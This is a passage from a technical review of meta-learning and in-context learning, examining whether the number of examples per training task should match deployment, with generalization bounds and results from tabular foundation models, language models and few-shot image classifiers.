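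These results seem to contradict those of Bai and colleagues, who also used miniImageNet. Saunshi and colleagues attribute the difference to a regularization penalty, which they understand the earlier reuse method to include in its training objective. When they penalized large weights in their own representation, reuse improved greatly and performed nearly as well as splitting. But the formulas of Bai and colleagues include the penalty only in the adaptation step, so the two papers differ on what the earlier experiment compared. At the least, reuse seems to need some added constraint on what it can learn, while splitting already imposes one.

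Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning*, use a stability argument to show that when each task's data is split into separate support and query sets, the generalization gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on the number of examples within each task. This agrees with the query-set bound derived earlier from Maurer's theorem. They also propose leave-one-out training, in which the learner adapts on all but one of a task's examples and is scored on the remaining one. This avoids reuse while adapting on nearly all the data, but it does not solve the problem of sample size. In the illustration with 25 examples, its multiplier would be 0.857.

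### Training on long records and adapting to short ones

Huang and Michailidis combine full-data training with a learner of the ratio kind. Each of their tasks is a system whose state, a list of $d$ numbers, changes according to $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\text{noise}$. The learner has to identify the $d\times d$ matrix $A$ from a short record. Meta-training uses long records of other systems to learn a bell-shaped prior for $A$ with center $W$ and covariance $V$, as well as the noise variance $\sigma^2$. After the learner has seen some transitions of a new system, with the states in $X$ and their successors in $Y$, the updated covariance and center are

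$$V'=\Big(V^{-1}+\frac{XX^\top}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad W'=\Big(\frac{YX^\top}{\sigma^2}+WV^{-1}\Big)V'.$$

The term $XX^\top$ grows with every transition, so the data get more weight relative to the prior as they accumulate. The same learned prior can therefore work for records of any length.

The training objective is the average loss under the posterior plus the posterior's KL divergence from the prior, along with a few penalties. Because the posterior is exact, the loss and the divergence add up to the negative log-probability of the whole record under the prior. By the chain rule of probability, this equals the sum of the losses from predicting each time step using the prior and all earlier steps. Training on a record with 25 transitions therefore includes practice at predicting a new transition after seeing 0, 1, and so on up to 24 earlier ones. Training on all the data thus covers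 prediction from as few examples as at deployment, and it avoids testing the learner on data it has already used without needing a separate query set.

Huang and Michailidis trained on 100 simulated systems. For each test system, the learner could choose how many of the available transitions to adapt on by checking its predictions on later transitions within the support window. In stable 50-dimensional systems, it chose 1.35 transitions on average. The table compares these results with those from always adapting on only the first transition. "Matrix error" is the squared error of the estimated $A$, and "rollout error" is the total squared error in predicting the next five states.

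| Method | Matrix error, one transition | Rollout error, one transition | Matrix error, chosen prefix | Rollout error, chosen prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Michailidis | 0.18 | 0.062 | 0.21 | 0.026 |
| Least squares on each task alone | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.84 | 0.026 |
| Ridge regression towards a pooled mean | 0.72 | 0.030 | 0.67 | 0.026 |
| MAML-style learner | 15.37 | 0.081 | 14.89 | 0.108 |

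The learned prior clearly helps recover the matrix. For predicting the system's next states, the method matches the simple alternatives if it can choose the prefix, but does about half as well if it must use exactly one transition. The method also needs more data than the chosen prefix contains, because the learner uses further transitions to make the choice.

One transition provides information about only one of the 50 directions, so the low matrix error must come almost entirely from the prior. The absolute size of that error is hard to interpret. Huang and Michailidis specify a variance between tasks of 0.5 for each entry of $A$, so the unseen directions alone should add about 1,200 to the squared error. Either the tasks varied much less than that or the reported errors are on another scale, so only the comparison between methods is informative.

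If the prior and noise variance are right, more data cannot increase the expected squared error of a Bayesian estimate. The learned prior also fails this check. In stable 10-dimensional systems, the matrix error rose from 0.0052 after one transition to 0.0076 after fifteen, which suggests that the learned variances give new data too much weight.

An ablation supports meta-training but doesn't show why it works. In 50 dimensions, replacing the learned prior with a generic one raised the matrix error from 0.21 to 24.8. A variant that directly maximized the probability of the records had an error of 1.22. Huang and Michailidis take this as evidence for their objective, although the two objectives are mathematically identical apart from the penalties. Removing any single penalty changed the error by less than 0.01, so the difference between 0.21 and 1.22 must come from the penalties in combination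 or from the details of the optimization.

Another test of the method used brain scans, with 200 regions per scan, 141 training tasks and 14 test tasks. The method had the lowest matrix error, though the reference matrices were themselves estimates. Its rollout error was 123.7, compared with 125.9 for ridge regression towards a pooled mean, but the difference was not statistically significant. It adapted on an average of 21 transitions instead of 61. The tasks were overlapping windows from the recordings, and the training and test sets were split by window, so a test task may closely resemble a training task.

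These experiments show that a prior learned from long records can be useful with short ones. They do not show that long records are better for training than short ones, because Huang and Michailidis did not train the same method on short prefixes. The MAML-style learner was trained on prefixes, but it differs from their method in almost every other respect.

### What a short record cannot guarantee

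The accompanying theory shows how much then rests on the prior. Let $Q_S$ be the posterior after the support prefix, and let $K$ be the number of later steps used as the query set. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_q(Q_S)\le\hat R_q(Q_S)+\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda K}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)+\sigma^2\lambda v .$$

Here $R_q$ is the expected squared error of one-step predictions on the query steps, $\hat R_q$ is the observed error, $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, and $v$ bounds how much the loss fluctuates. The bound needs the query data, so nobody can compute it at deployment. The divergence term is also unnecessary, because the theorem only requires $P$ to be fixed before the query steps. $Q_S$ is also fixed by then, so setting $P=Q_S$ makes the term zero.

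Huang and Michailidis's guarantee from the support prefix alone requires the later states to move in directions that the prefix has already covered. Let $\hat\Sigma_S$ and $\hat\Sigma_q$ be the averages of $xx^\top$ over the support and query states, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest number for which $\gamma\hat\Sigma_S-\hat\Sigma_q$ has no negative eigenvalues (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to the earlier one). The observed query error is then at most $4\gamma$ times the support error, plus noise terms. For stable systems with long enough records, $\gamma$ is at most 3.

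If the prefix has fewer transitions than the state has dimensions, $\gamma$ is infinite, because the prefix leaves some directions unexplored and noise pushes the system into them almost immediately. No proof can avoid this, because two systems that differ only in the unexplored directions produce the same support data. In the brain scans, 21 transitions cover at most 21 of 200 directions. Huang and Michailidis derive a second bound that stays finite, but it contains the distance between the posterior and the true matrix, which depends on how good the prior is. They do not bound how the prior improves with the number of training tasks. In simulations, going from 5 to 100 training tasks reduced the matrix error by about 90%.

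This result can support the case for using all the data, since a learner with a very short record relies almost entirely on its prior, and long records contain more information about the environment. But it does not show that adapting on long records in training is better than adapting on short ones and scoring on the rest of the data.

### Ordinary classifiers and their embeddings

*Boosting Meta-Training with Base Class Information for Few-Shot Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the history of a simpler method that challenged episodic training for images. Several groups trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once, removed its final layer and used the rest as an embedding. For each new task, they fitted a small classifier to the embeddings of the support examples. This method performed comparably to meta-learning, although the network had never been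 trained on small support sets.

One reason may be that episodes use their images inefficiently. A 5-way 1-shot episode with 15 queries per class has 80 images, which form 3,160 pairs. A matching network makes only 375 comparisons, between each of the 75 queries and each of the 5 support images. Laenen and Bertinetto (2021), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, tested this explanation on matching networks and prototypical networks. Prototypical networks average the support embeddings of each class and assign a query to the class with the nearest average. Laenen and Bertinetto removed the division into support and query sets and computed the training loss by comparing the images in a batch with one another. These simpler versions did better on several few-shot datasets.

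This use of all the data differs from the full-data training in Ding and colleagues' theorem because the network learns an embedding from all the examples, but no base learner adapts on hundreds of examples during training. Comparing each image with other individual images resembles one-shot classification. The rule that later turns the support set into a classifier can also adjust to the number of examples, as the ratio does in the illustration. A class average becomes more precise with each example, without any change to the embedding. The best embedding may still depend on the number of shots, because an embedding with many directions needs more examples to average out the noise.

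Meta-Baseline combines the two approaches. It first trains an ordinary classifier and then continues with episodes, comparing each query with the class averages of the support set. Jiang and colleagues reran the second stage on miniImageNet with 5-way 5-shot episodes. Accuracy on validation classes rose and then fell, ending below that of a prototypical network trained with episodes from the start. Earlier work on Meta-Baseline had found that accuracy on new examples of the training classes kept improving while accuracy on new classes declined.

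The decline occurred even though the episodes had the same form as the validation tasks, including the same number of examples. Jiang and colleagues also froze the embedding at different points of the second stage and refitted the original classifier. Its accuracy rose and fell similarly, which suggests that training on the episodes gradually erased general features learned in the first stage. Their method alternates between the two kinds of training and improves on existing systems by about one percentage point.

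Supporters of matching can point to the initial rise, which shows that some episodic training helps even after ordinary training. They can also object that these experiments change the loss, the number of classes per update and the number of comparisons along with the number of support examples. An ordinary classifier that beats an episodic learner is evidence against using small episodes to learn an embedding, but it doesn't show that a base learner should adapt on hundreds of examples in training when it will get five in deployment.

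### Small inputs with well-informed targets

Chao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning*, describe a way to keep the small support set and still use the rest of each task's data. They treat a whole task as one labelled example. The input is a training set as small as the one available in deployment, such as one image per class, and the label is a strong classifier trained on many more images of the same classes. Meta-training trains the base learner to predict the strong classifier from the small set.

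In the illustration, the learner would predict the average of all 25 examples from one of them. The best multiplier is 0.232, slightly above the ideal 0.2 because the average includes the example itself. This multiplier gives a deployment error of 0.805, compared with 0.80 for perfect matched training. Excluding the example from the average makes the best multiplier exactly 0.2.

It is less clear how to measure the distance to the target for neural networks. Chao and colleagues discuss two options. The first is the squared difference between the weights of the two classifiers, but networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. The second is to compare the classifiers' losses on a separate validation set. If the strong classifier has the lowest possible loss on that set, its loss is a constant that does not affect training, and the objective reduces to the adapted predictor's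 validation loss. This is matched training with a query set, which the developer can make as large as the data allow.

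## The case for training on a range of example counts: language and tabular models

Matched training requires the developer to know how many examples a deployment task will have, which is often impossible. A program that fills in missing spreadsheet entries may get a table with 20 complete rows from one user and 200,000 from the next. The developer can instead train a single model on tasks of many sizes. Some prototypical networks are trained this way, with varying numbers of shots, as are most models that learn from examples in their input.

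### What a mixture of sizes costs

The one-number illustration from the previous section, in which a learner multiplies the average of its examples by a learned number, shows when mixing example counts does harm. Suppose half of the training tasks have one example and the other half have 25. The table compares the resulting squared errors with those from training on a single example count.

| Examples per training task | Error with 1 example | Error with 25 examples |
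|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 2.99 | 0.14 |
| 1 or 25, one multiplier for both | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 or 25, a multiplier for each size | 0.80 | 0.14 |

A single multiplier has to serve both sizes, so at each size it does worse than a multiplier trained for that size. A learner that takes the number of examples into account avoids this problem because its answer after one example doesn't constrain its answer after 25. With unlimited tasks, it reaches the lowest error at both sizes, whatever the proportions of the mixture.

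A guarantee can also cover many support sizes with only a slightly looser bound. If every training task has more than 100 examples, the developer can run one episode on each task for every support size from 1 to 100, and apply the query-set bound derived earlier from Maurer's theorem to each size. If the bound for each size fails with probability at most $\delta/100$, all hundred bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Using $\delta/100$ instead of $\delta$ adds $\ln 100$ to the numerator under the square root. In the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, this raises the bound on the gap between observed error and transfer risk from 9.3 to 10.4 percentage points. The observed errors may still be high at some sizes if the learner can't do well at all of them.

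### In-context learning as meta-training

In-context learning adapts a network to a task without changing its weights. The user puts a few solved examples into the model's input, followed by an unsolved one, and the model predicts the missing answer. For example, the input might pair the English words "bread" and "sea" with the French "pain" and "mer", then end with "moon". The solved examples, called demonstrations, are the support set, and the unsolved example is the query.

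Most of these models are transformers. A transformer combines information from different items of its input through attention, a weighted average that gives more weight to better-matching items. A matching network makes its predictions in much the same way.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* that training a transformer to do this is a form of meta-training. In their model, the training text covers many topics drawn from a distribution, just as Baxter's tasks are drawn from an environment. The transformer is then given a prompt on a new topic. Its weights hold what the topics have in common, and reading the prompt takes the place of the base learner.

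Language models learn by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. A training sequence with 64 solved examples therefore includes practice with every smaller number of examples, weighted equally, as the long records of Huang and Michailidis do. Ordinary next-token training covers a range of example counts by default, and a developer who wants to train on a single count has to restrict the loss to the final answer.

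### Language models trained on demonstrations

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 Large on many language tasks, one task per step. At each step they placed 16 solved examples before another example and trained the model only on the last answer. On new tasks, again with 16 examples, the trained model did better than the original GPT-2 and better than a model trained on the same tasks without solved examples. In *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) used a similar method on two-class text tasks. It beat prompting an untuned model by 10 points of AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which guessing scores 50, and beat MAML by 6 points.

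Training with demonstrations clearly helped, but these comparisons can't show that the number of demonstrations in training had to match the number at test, because the models trained without demonstrations had also never seen the layout of the test prompts.

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against strict matching. Training on a mix of prompts, some with only an instruction and others that also had demonstrations or worked-out reasoning, improved results by at least 2% in every setting. This included tests without demonstrations, where matched training would have used only instructions. However, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) got mixed results in *OPT-IML* when they added demonstrations to the training prompts of much larger models.

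All of these models are now several generations old. More recently, in *MachineLearningLM* (2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic tables written out as text, with up to 1,024 labeled rows in each prompt. On real tables, the model's accuracy kept rising as the number of labeled rows in the prompt grew from 8 to 1,024.

### Tabular models and the sizes they train on

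Models built specifically for tables give more detailed evidence. A tabular foundation model takes in a table's labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, write the training objective of such models as

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[-\ln q_\theta(y_{\text{test}}\mid x_{\text{test}},\mathcal D_{\text{train}})\big].$$

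Here $\mathcal D$ is a whole dataset, $\mathcal D_{\text{train}}$ contains its labelled rows, and $q_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Each dataset is an episode with separate support and query sets. With enough capacity and training, the network approaches the Bayesian prediction for the distribution that produced the datasets.

That distribution is usually artificial. In TabICLv2, a program draws a random graph of variables, makes each variable a random function of its parents, and passes random numbers through the graph. Some of the variables become the table's columns and one becomes the label. The developer can generate as many independent tasks as the available computing power allows. TabICLv2 was trained on about 35 million datasets, far more than the number of independent tasks the classes of miniImageNet can provide, so a bound's penalty for learning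 from a limited number of tasks is small. The larger danger is that real tables differ from the synthetic ones.

The developer also chooses the number of rows. In the table below, the figures for TabPFNv2 come from *TabOmics* (2026) and *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the company Prior Labs. The rest come from *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, which give figures for their own models.

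| Model | Rows per dataset in pretraining | Rows in later use |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | up to 2,048 for training | up to 10,000 |
| TabICL | up to 60,000 | up to 500,000 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,024, then 400–10,240, then 400–60,000 | 16 to about 600,000 |

Qu and colleagues tested TabICLv2 after each of its three training stages, which gives the clearest view of what the sizes contribute. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 real datasets, its average rank among competing methods improved from 9.94 to 5.69 and then to 5.41. On datasets with more than 10,000 rows, it improved from 14.91 to 5.50 and then to 4.71. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, ranked 14.60 on these larger datasets, so TabICLv2 was about as good after the first stage and well ahead after the third.

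The later stages also added training time, but only a tenth as many steps as the first stage, and the improvement was much greater on large tables than overall. The larger training sizes are therefore the most likely cause. Training on about a thousand rows did not prepare the model well for tables with tens of thousands.

In the last two stages, Qu and colleagues drew the sizes from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling of the size the same probability. With sizes ranging from 400 to 60,000 rows, about 18% of the datasets have fewer than 1,000. A uniform distribution would leave only 1% below that size, so the model would be trained on few small tables.

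### Outside the training range

TabICLv2 was trained on datasets with at least about 300 labelled rows. Qu and colleagues tested it on 220 real datasets with 16 labelled rows each, which four-fold cross-validation reduced to 12 rows per fit. Among nine methods, it came second in both two-class problems and regression, behind a version of TabPFN-2.5 tuned on real data. Matching the number of examples was evidently not necessary for good results on small tables, though it might have improved them. Qu and colleagues expect that smaller training datasets would help, but they did not test this.

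They also compared TabICLv2 with Claude Opus 4.6, a general language model that read the tables as text. Over nine datasets, the language model was slightly more accurate with 8 rows, at 53.6% against 51.5%. TabICLv2, which had been trained only on tables with hundreds of rows, was more accurate with 16 rows, at 58.6% against 54.1%, and with 64 rows, at 65.9% against 60.6%.

Going above the training range causes a different problem, because the relevant row's share of attention can shrink as rows are added. Attention computes a matching score for each row, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total. Suppose one relevant row has a score of 7 and all the others have a score of 0. The relevant row gets 52% of the weight among 1,000 rows, but only 7% among 15,000. If the scores instead grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rows, the relevant row still gets 53%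 among 15,000.

TabICLv2 has a learned version of this correction. Qu and colleagues tested it on an artificial problem with a single relevant row, using models trained only on datasets of 1,024 rows. Without the correction, the model failed once there were 15,000 irrelevant rows, but with it, accuracy stayed at 100%. So the apparent need to match sizes comes partly from a defect in the architecture, which the developer can fix without training on larger tables.

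*TabPFN-3* extends the tested range further, to a million rows, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) supports a million rows with up to 6,000 columns. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) includes an experiment that tests several models on predicting cooking times, with row counts that go well past the 60,000-row limit of TabICLv2's training. The table gives their root-mean-square errors.

| Model | 10,000 rows | 80,000 rows | 640,000 rows |
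|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.4940 | 0.4894 | 0.4881 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.4917 | 0.4878 | 0.4870 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.4909 | 0.4866 | 0.4842 |

TabICLv2 keeps improving beyond its training range, though more slowly. The slowdown may be unrelated to that range, because TabPFN-3, which Prior Labs designed for a million rows, gains even less from the last eightfold increase. These results come from only one dataset, and the differences are small.

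More rows do not always help. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper about the model of that name, describes a regression problem with 100 input columns that all contribute equally to the answer. The model did much worse than ordinary least squares, and larger samples did not improve its predictions. The paper suggests that such problems were rare in the synthetic training data, which are not public. If so, the error comes from the kinds of task the model was trained on, and changing the number of examples per training task would not have corrected it.

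### A model that needs matched training

Theoretical work on in-context learning can separate these effects, provided that it distinguishes the number of examples in training prompts, $m'$, from the number at deployment, $m$. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, make this distinction for a very simple transformer. It has a single layer, and its attention uses the raw matching scores without exponentiating them. Each task is a linear function $y=\langle w,x\rangle$ of $d$ inputs. For independent inputs with variance 1, their formula for a prompt with one task becomes

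$$\hat y=c\;x^\top\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m x_iy_i\Big),\qquad c=\frac{m'}{m'+d+1}.$$

The term in brackets estimates the task's weights $w$, and $c$ shrinks the estimate. The shrinkage depends on the training length but not on the deployment length. If $w$ has length one, the expected squared error is

$$(1-c)^2+\frac{(d+1)c^2}{m},$$

which is smallest when $m'=m$. With three inputs this is exactly the multiplier learner of the illustration, so after training on 25 examples it does worse on one example than if it always answered zero.

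Matched training is right for this network because the network cannot adjust to the number of examples it receives. The attention in TabICLv2 takes the logarithm of that number as an input, so it can learn a different correction for each count.

Li and colleagues are mainly interested in prompts that contain several tasks in a row. Their simple network averages the examples of all tasks so far. If both training and deployment prompts are long, the remaining error on task $t$ is

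$$\Big\|\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t w_s-w_t\Big\|^2 .$$

For two tasks whose weight vectors have length one and are perpendicular, this is 0.5, however many examples the prompt contains. A longer context can then do harm, since a prompt with only the second task's examples would bring the error close to zero. (The same concern arises when a system retrieves demonstrations from another domain.)

A real language model performs better. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct examples of sentiment classification, then an equal number of examples of sorting news articles into four topics. The table shows its accuracy on the news task.

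| Examples per task | News examples only | Sentiment examples first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| 19 | 66.8% | 68.4% |

The earlier sentiment task greatly reduced accuracy with one example per task but not with 19. The simple theory predicts that this interference would persist, so the language model must be doing something better than averaging. More surprisingly, accuracy without the sentiment examples was lower with 19 news examples than with one, so a model that has seen prompts of many lengths does not necessarily improve with every added example.

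When the prompt ended with a sentiment question instead, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 47.2% with one example per task. That is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, which suggests the model sometimes answered with a news topic. If so, part of what Li and colleagues call forgetting is confusion about the answer format.

### Bounds for in-context learning

Gong and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayesian bound that also keeps the two lengths apart. The model trains on $n$ topics with $s$ sequences each. Let $\ell'$ be the number of tokens in a training sequence and $\ell$ the number in a deployment prompt. Apart from factors that depend on the model and its optimization, the bound on the expected loss for new topics is of order

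$$\frac1{\sqrt{n\ell}}+\frac1{\sqrt{ns\ell'}}.$$

The structure resembles that of the two-step bounds for meta-learning. One term covers generalization from the training topics to new topics, and the other covers generalization from the training sequences to new sequences on the same topics. The divergence is between distributions over all of the network's weights, and one way to keep it small is to learn the prior from some of the training topics.

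The bound contains both lengths but has no term like Ding and colleagues' $\Delta_\lambda$ that penalizes a difference between them. Increasing either length always lowers the bound, so a developer can't use it to choose a training length for a given prompt length.

The factor $\ell$ in the first term also seems too favourable. If a model predicts half of all topics perfectly and makes the same error on every token of the other half, its average loss over $n$ sampled topics differs from the true average by about $1/\sqrt n$ times that error, however long the prompts are. Longer prompts can help a model work out the current topic, but they provide no information about topics missing from its training.

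In one experiment, Gong and colleagues trained GPT-2 on an artificial language with ten topics and tested it on prompts of 128 tokens. Training on sequences of 10,240 tokens gave better results than training on sequences of 1,280, although the shorter ones were closer to the test length. However, the longer sequences contained eight times as much text, and each included practice on short prefixes.

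Two other analyses use a single length for training and deployment. In Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, the error in identifying a new task $\theta^*$ from $m$ examples is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\pi(\theta^*))}{m},$$

plus a term that hardly depends on the training distribution $\pi$. The numerator has the same form as the PAC-Bayesian price for choosing a single predictor from a prior. For a task ten units from the center of a standard bell curve, its leading part is 50. A Student distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavier tails, meaning that it produces more extreme tasks, and reduces this to about 9. The model then needs far fewer examples to recognize the unusual task.

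Heavy tails also make training harder. Azizian and Hasan's bound on the gap between error on training tasks and error on new tasks weakens as extreme tasks become more common, because a limited number of training tasks represents them poorly. In their regression experiments with unlimited training tasks, training on a heavy-tailed distribution gave better results on tasks far from the center and worse results on tasks near it. With few training tasks, the advantage on distant tasks disappeared.

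In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) also assume equal lengths. Their error bound has one term that falls roughly like $m^{-1/3}$ as the prompt length $m$ grows, and another that depends on $m^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, each from a different task. Azizian and Hasan's bound behaves similarly when the examples are independent, with a gap that grows like $m/\sqrt n$. In both cases, doubling the prompt length requires about four times as many training tasks to keep that part of the bound constant. These are upper bounds and may overstate how many tasks are needed, but they include a drawback of long training prompts that is missing from Gong and colleagues' bound.

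### Number, format or tasks

The gains from training on demonstrations could come from practice with the right number of examples, from familiarity with the prompt's format, or from the tasks themselves. The first two are hard to separate in language models because adding demonstrations to a prompt also changes its format.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, treat the model as an ideal Bayesian predictor that infers the task from the prompt, and show that the influence of the prompt's wording then shrinks exponentially as demonstrations are added. If a misleading instruction favours the wrong task by a factor of 100 and each demonstration favours the right task by a factor of two, seven demonstrations outweigh the instruction, and after twenty the odds are about 10,000 to one for the right task. The result doesn't hold when every demonstration comes with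 a different wrong instruction.

Their tests on Qwen3-235B are consistent with this. The model had to add numbers in prompts where a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign. With few demonstrations, its output was sensitive to the sign, but it became less so as the number of demonstrations rose towards 50. When the wrong sign varied at random from one demonstration to the next, the sensitivity grew instead.

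Familiarity with the format should therefore matter most when there are few demonstrations, which is also when a mismatch between the number of examples in training and deployment is easiest to suspect. Familiarity can't explain TabICLv2's gains from its later training stages, because the model receives tables in the same form at every size. Training on a range of sizes improved its results on large tables.

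The number of demonstrations is also a crude measure of how much information they give the model. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen-235B eight solved examples and asked it to name the sport associated with a country. It was right 20% of the time when the examples fitted several possible rules, and 60% of the time when they pointed clearly to one. Matching the number of examples in training to the number in deployment would treat these two prompts as equivalent.

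The choice of training tasks has the largest effects. Shi and colleagues trained one transformer on a broad family of quadratic functions, each described by 21 numbers, and another on a hidden subfamily whose functions take only two numbers to describe. On tasks from the subfamily, the specialized model had a squared error of 0.078 after four examples at deployment, whereas the general model had an error of 0.267 after twenty.

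Qu and colleagues similarly found that the synthetic data generator mattered more than any other component they varied. The diversity of the datasets mattered more than their number. TabICLv2 trained on about a quarter as many datasets as TabPFNv2 but reached a better average rank on TALENT (4.66 versus 8.82), though their architectures also differ.

For models that can adjust to the number of examples, the evidence favours training on a broad range of example counts over matching the deployment count exactly. Most of the benefit comes from the variety and relevance of the tasks. The range of counts matters mainly when deployment would otherwise go far beyond the counts seen in training. The case for matching a single count is stronger for a learner with a fixed correction, such as the simple transformer of Li and colleagues or MAML with a fixed step size.

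## What experiments show when the number of examples is varied

The most direct test of whether mismatch raises the error is to train copies of the same system with different numbers of shots, then test each copy at several numbers of shots. Cao and colleagues did this with prototypical networks. Their study and most others on this question used small image classifiers and appeared between 2019 and 2022, so the differences in accuracy are more informative today than the accuracies themselves.

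### Why the best embedding can depend on the number of shots

A prototypical network gives each class a probability proportional to $e^{-r^2}$, where $r$ is the distance from the query's embedding to the average embedding of the class's $k$ support images. One trained network can therefore handle any number of shots, but its accuracy depends on how far apart the class means are and how much images vary within each class. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the class means and $\Sigma_c$ the covariance of single images around their class mean. An average of $k$ images has covariance $\Sigma_c/k$ and the query adds another $\Sigma_c$, so the noise in the comparison has covariance $(1+\frac1k)\Sigma_c$.

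For tasks with two bell-shaped classes of equal covariance and means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, Cao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the accuracy $A$:

$$A\ge\frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)^2}{8\left(1+\frac1k\right)^2\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c^2)+16\left(1+\frac1k\right)\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c\Sigma)+\mathbb E\,\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^4}.$$

Their theorem omits $\Sigma$ from the second term of the denominator, but the lemma behind it includes it. The proof takes the squared distance from the query to the wrong class average and subtracts the squared distance to the right one. The prediction is correct when this difference is positive. The difference has mean $\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2$, and the proof applies the one-sided Chebyshev inequality to its mean and variance to get a lower bound on the probability of a correct prediction.

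The factor $1+\frac1k$ falls from 2 at one shot to 1.2 at five and 1.1 at ten, so noise within classes is most harmful at one shot. Cao and colleagues suppose that meta-training raises this bound. If so, training with one shot mainly reduces the noise within classes, while training with ten shots mainly spreads the classes apart.

A simple case shows how the best embedding can change. Suppose the class means follow a bell curve, both kinds of variance are the same in each of $d$ directions, and the variance within classes is $v$ times the variance between them. The bound then simplifies to

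$$A\ge\frac{d}{d+2\left(1+\left(1+\frac1k\right)v\right)^2}.$$

With an embedding of 20 directions and $v=1$, it guarantees 53% at one shot and 69% at ten. With a larger, noisier embedding of 50 directions and $v=2$, the guarantee is lower at one shot (50%) but higher at ten (71%).

The bound is too weak to predict how much accuracy falls when the number of examples differs between training and deployment. Guessing is 50% accurate in a two-class task and 20% accurate in a five-class task. For five classes, Cao and colleagues combine the bounds for pairs of classes, and the result exceeds 20% only if the pairwise bounds average more than 80%.

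Their measurements agree with the predicted direction. As the number of training shots rose, the ratio of variance between classes to variance within classes fell, and the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the total variance rose. Both trends appeared in two network architectures and three datasets. Duan, Kang and colleagues found the second trend in MAML too (*Rethinking the Number of Shots in Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, 2022). On miniImageNet, its features needed 80 directions after training with one shot, 157 after five and 179 after seven.

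### Accuracy at different training and test shots

For the main comparison, Cao and colleagues trained four-layer networks on miniImageNet for 50,000 episodes each. Every episode had 20 classes and 15 queries per class, and only the number of support images differed between the networks. The table gives the networks' accuracy on 5-way tasks with new classes.

| Shots in training | 1 test shot | 2 test shots | 4 test shots | 5 test shots | 10 test shots |
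|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.89% | 56.54% | 63.12% | 64.70% | 68.90% |
| 5 | 44.75% | 56.61% | 65.32% | 67.23% | 72.36% |
| 10 | 39.99% | 52.73% | 63.41% | 66.23% | 72.47% |

Training with the same number of shots as at test time gives the best result at one, five and ten shots, but the effect of a mismatch varies. At one test shot, training with ten shots is 8.9 percentage points worse than training with one. At ten test shots, training with one is 3.6 points worse than training with ten, and training with five is almost as good as training with ten. Training with too many shots mainly hurts results on the smallest support sets. With two test shots, the network trained on five does as well as the one trained on one, and with four test shots, so does the network trained on ten.

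The networks were trained on the same number of episodes but different numbers of images, because a ten-shot episode has 500 images and a one-shot episode has 320. The extra images should favour the network trained on ten shots, so they cannot explain its poor one-shot result, though they may contribute to its advantage on ten-shot tasks. Training and test episodes are also matched only in shots per class. A one-shot training episode with 20 classes has 20 support images, while the one-shot test task has five.

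The pattern has exceptions. On Omniglot, the four-layer network trained on one shot reached 98.89% accuracy in five-shot tests, compared with 98.78% for the one trained on five, a difference within the margin of error. On tieredImageNet, a larger dataset whose test classes come from different broad categories than its training classes, the four-layer network trained on five shots had the highest accuracy in the ten-shot test, at 72.05%, compared with 71.03% for the one trained on ten. With a seven-layer network, training on ten shots gave slightly higher accuracy in the five-shot test than training on five (69.37% compared with 69.12%).

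Other systems show the same pattern. Duan and colleagues found that the one-shot accuracy of ordinary MAML fell as they increased the number of training shots. In *Few-Shot Meta Learning for Recognizing Facial Phenotypes of Genetic Disorders* (2022), training with more shots improved results on frequent disorders, but four shots did worse than two or three on rare ones. However, some disorders had only five training photographs, so a four-shot episode left only one for the query set, which may partly explain the worse results.

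### Avoiding the loss without matching

Cao and colleagues also trained networks with a random number of shots, from one to ten, in each episode. Across both image datasets, both architectures and tests with one, five and ten shots, this mixed training ranged from 1.7 points worse than matched training to 1.0 points better, and was 0.2 points worse on average. They describe the results as mediocre at every number of test shots, but these figures are more favourable than that. A developer who does not know how many examples a deployment task will have therefore loses little by training on a range.

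Another remedy is to change the embedding after training. Cao and colleagues compute the covariance of the class means across the training classes, $\Sigma_\mu$, and the average covariance within classes, $\bar\Sigma_s$. They then keep only the 60 leading eigenvectors of

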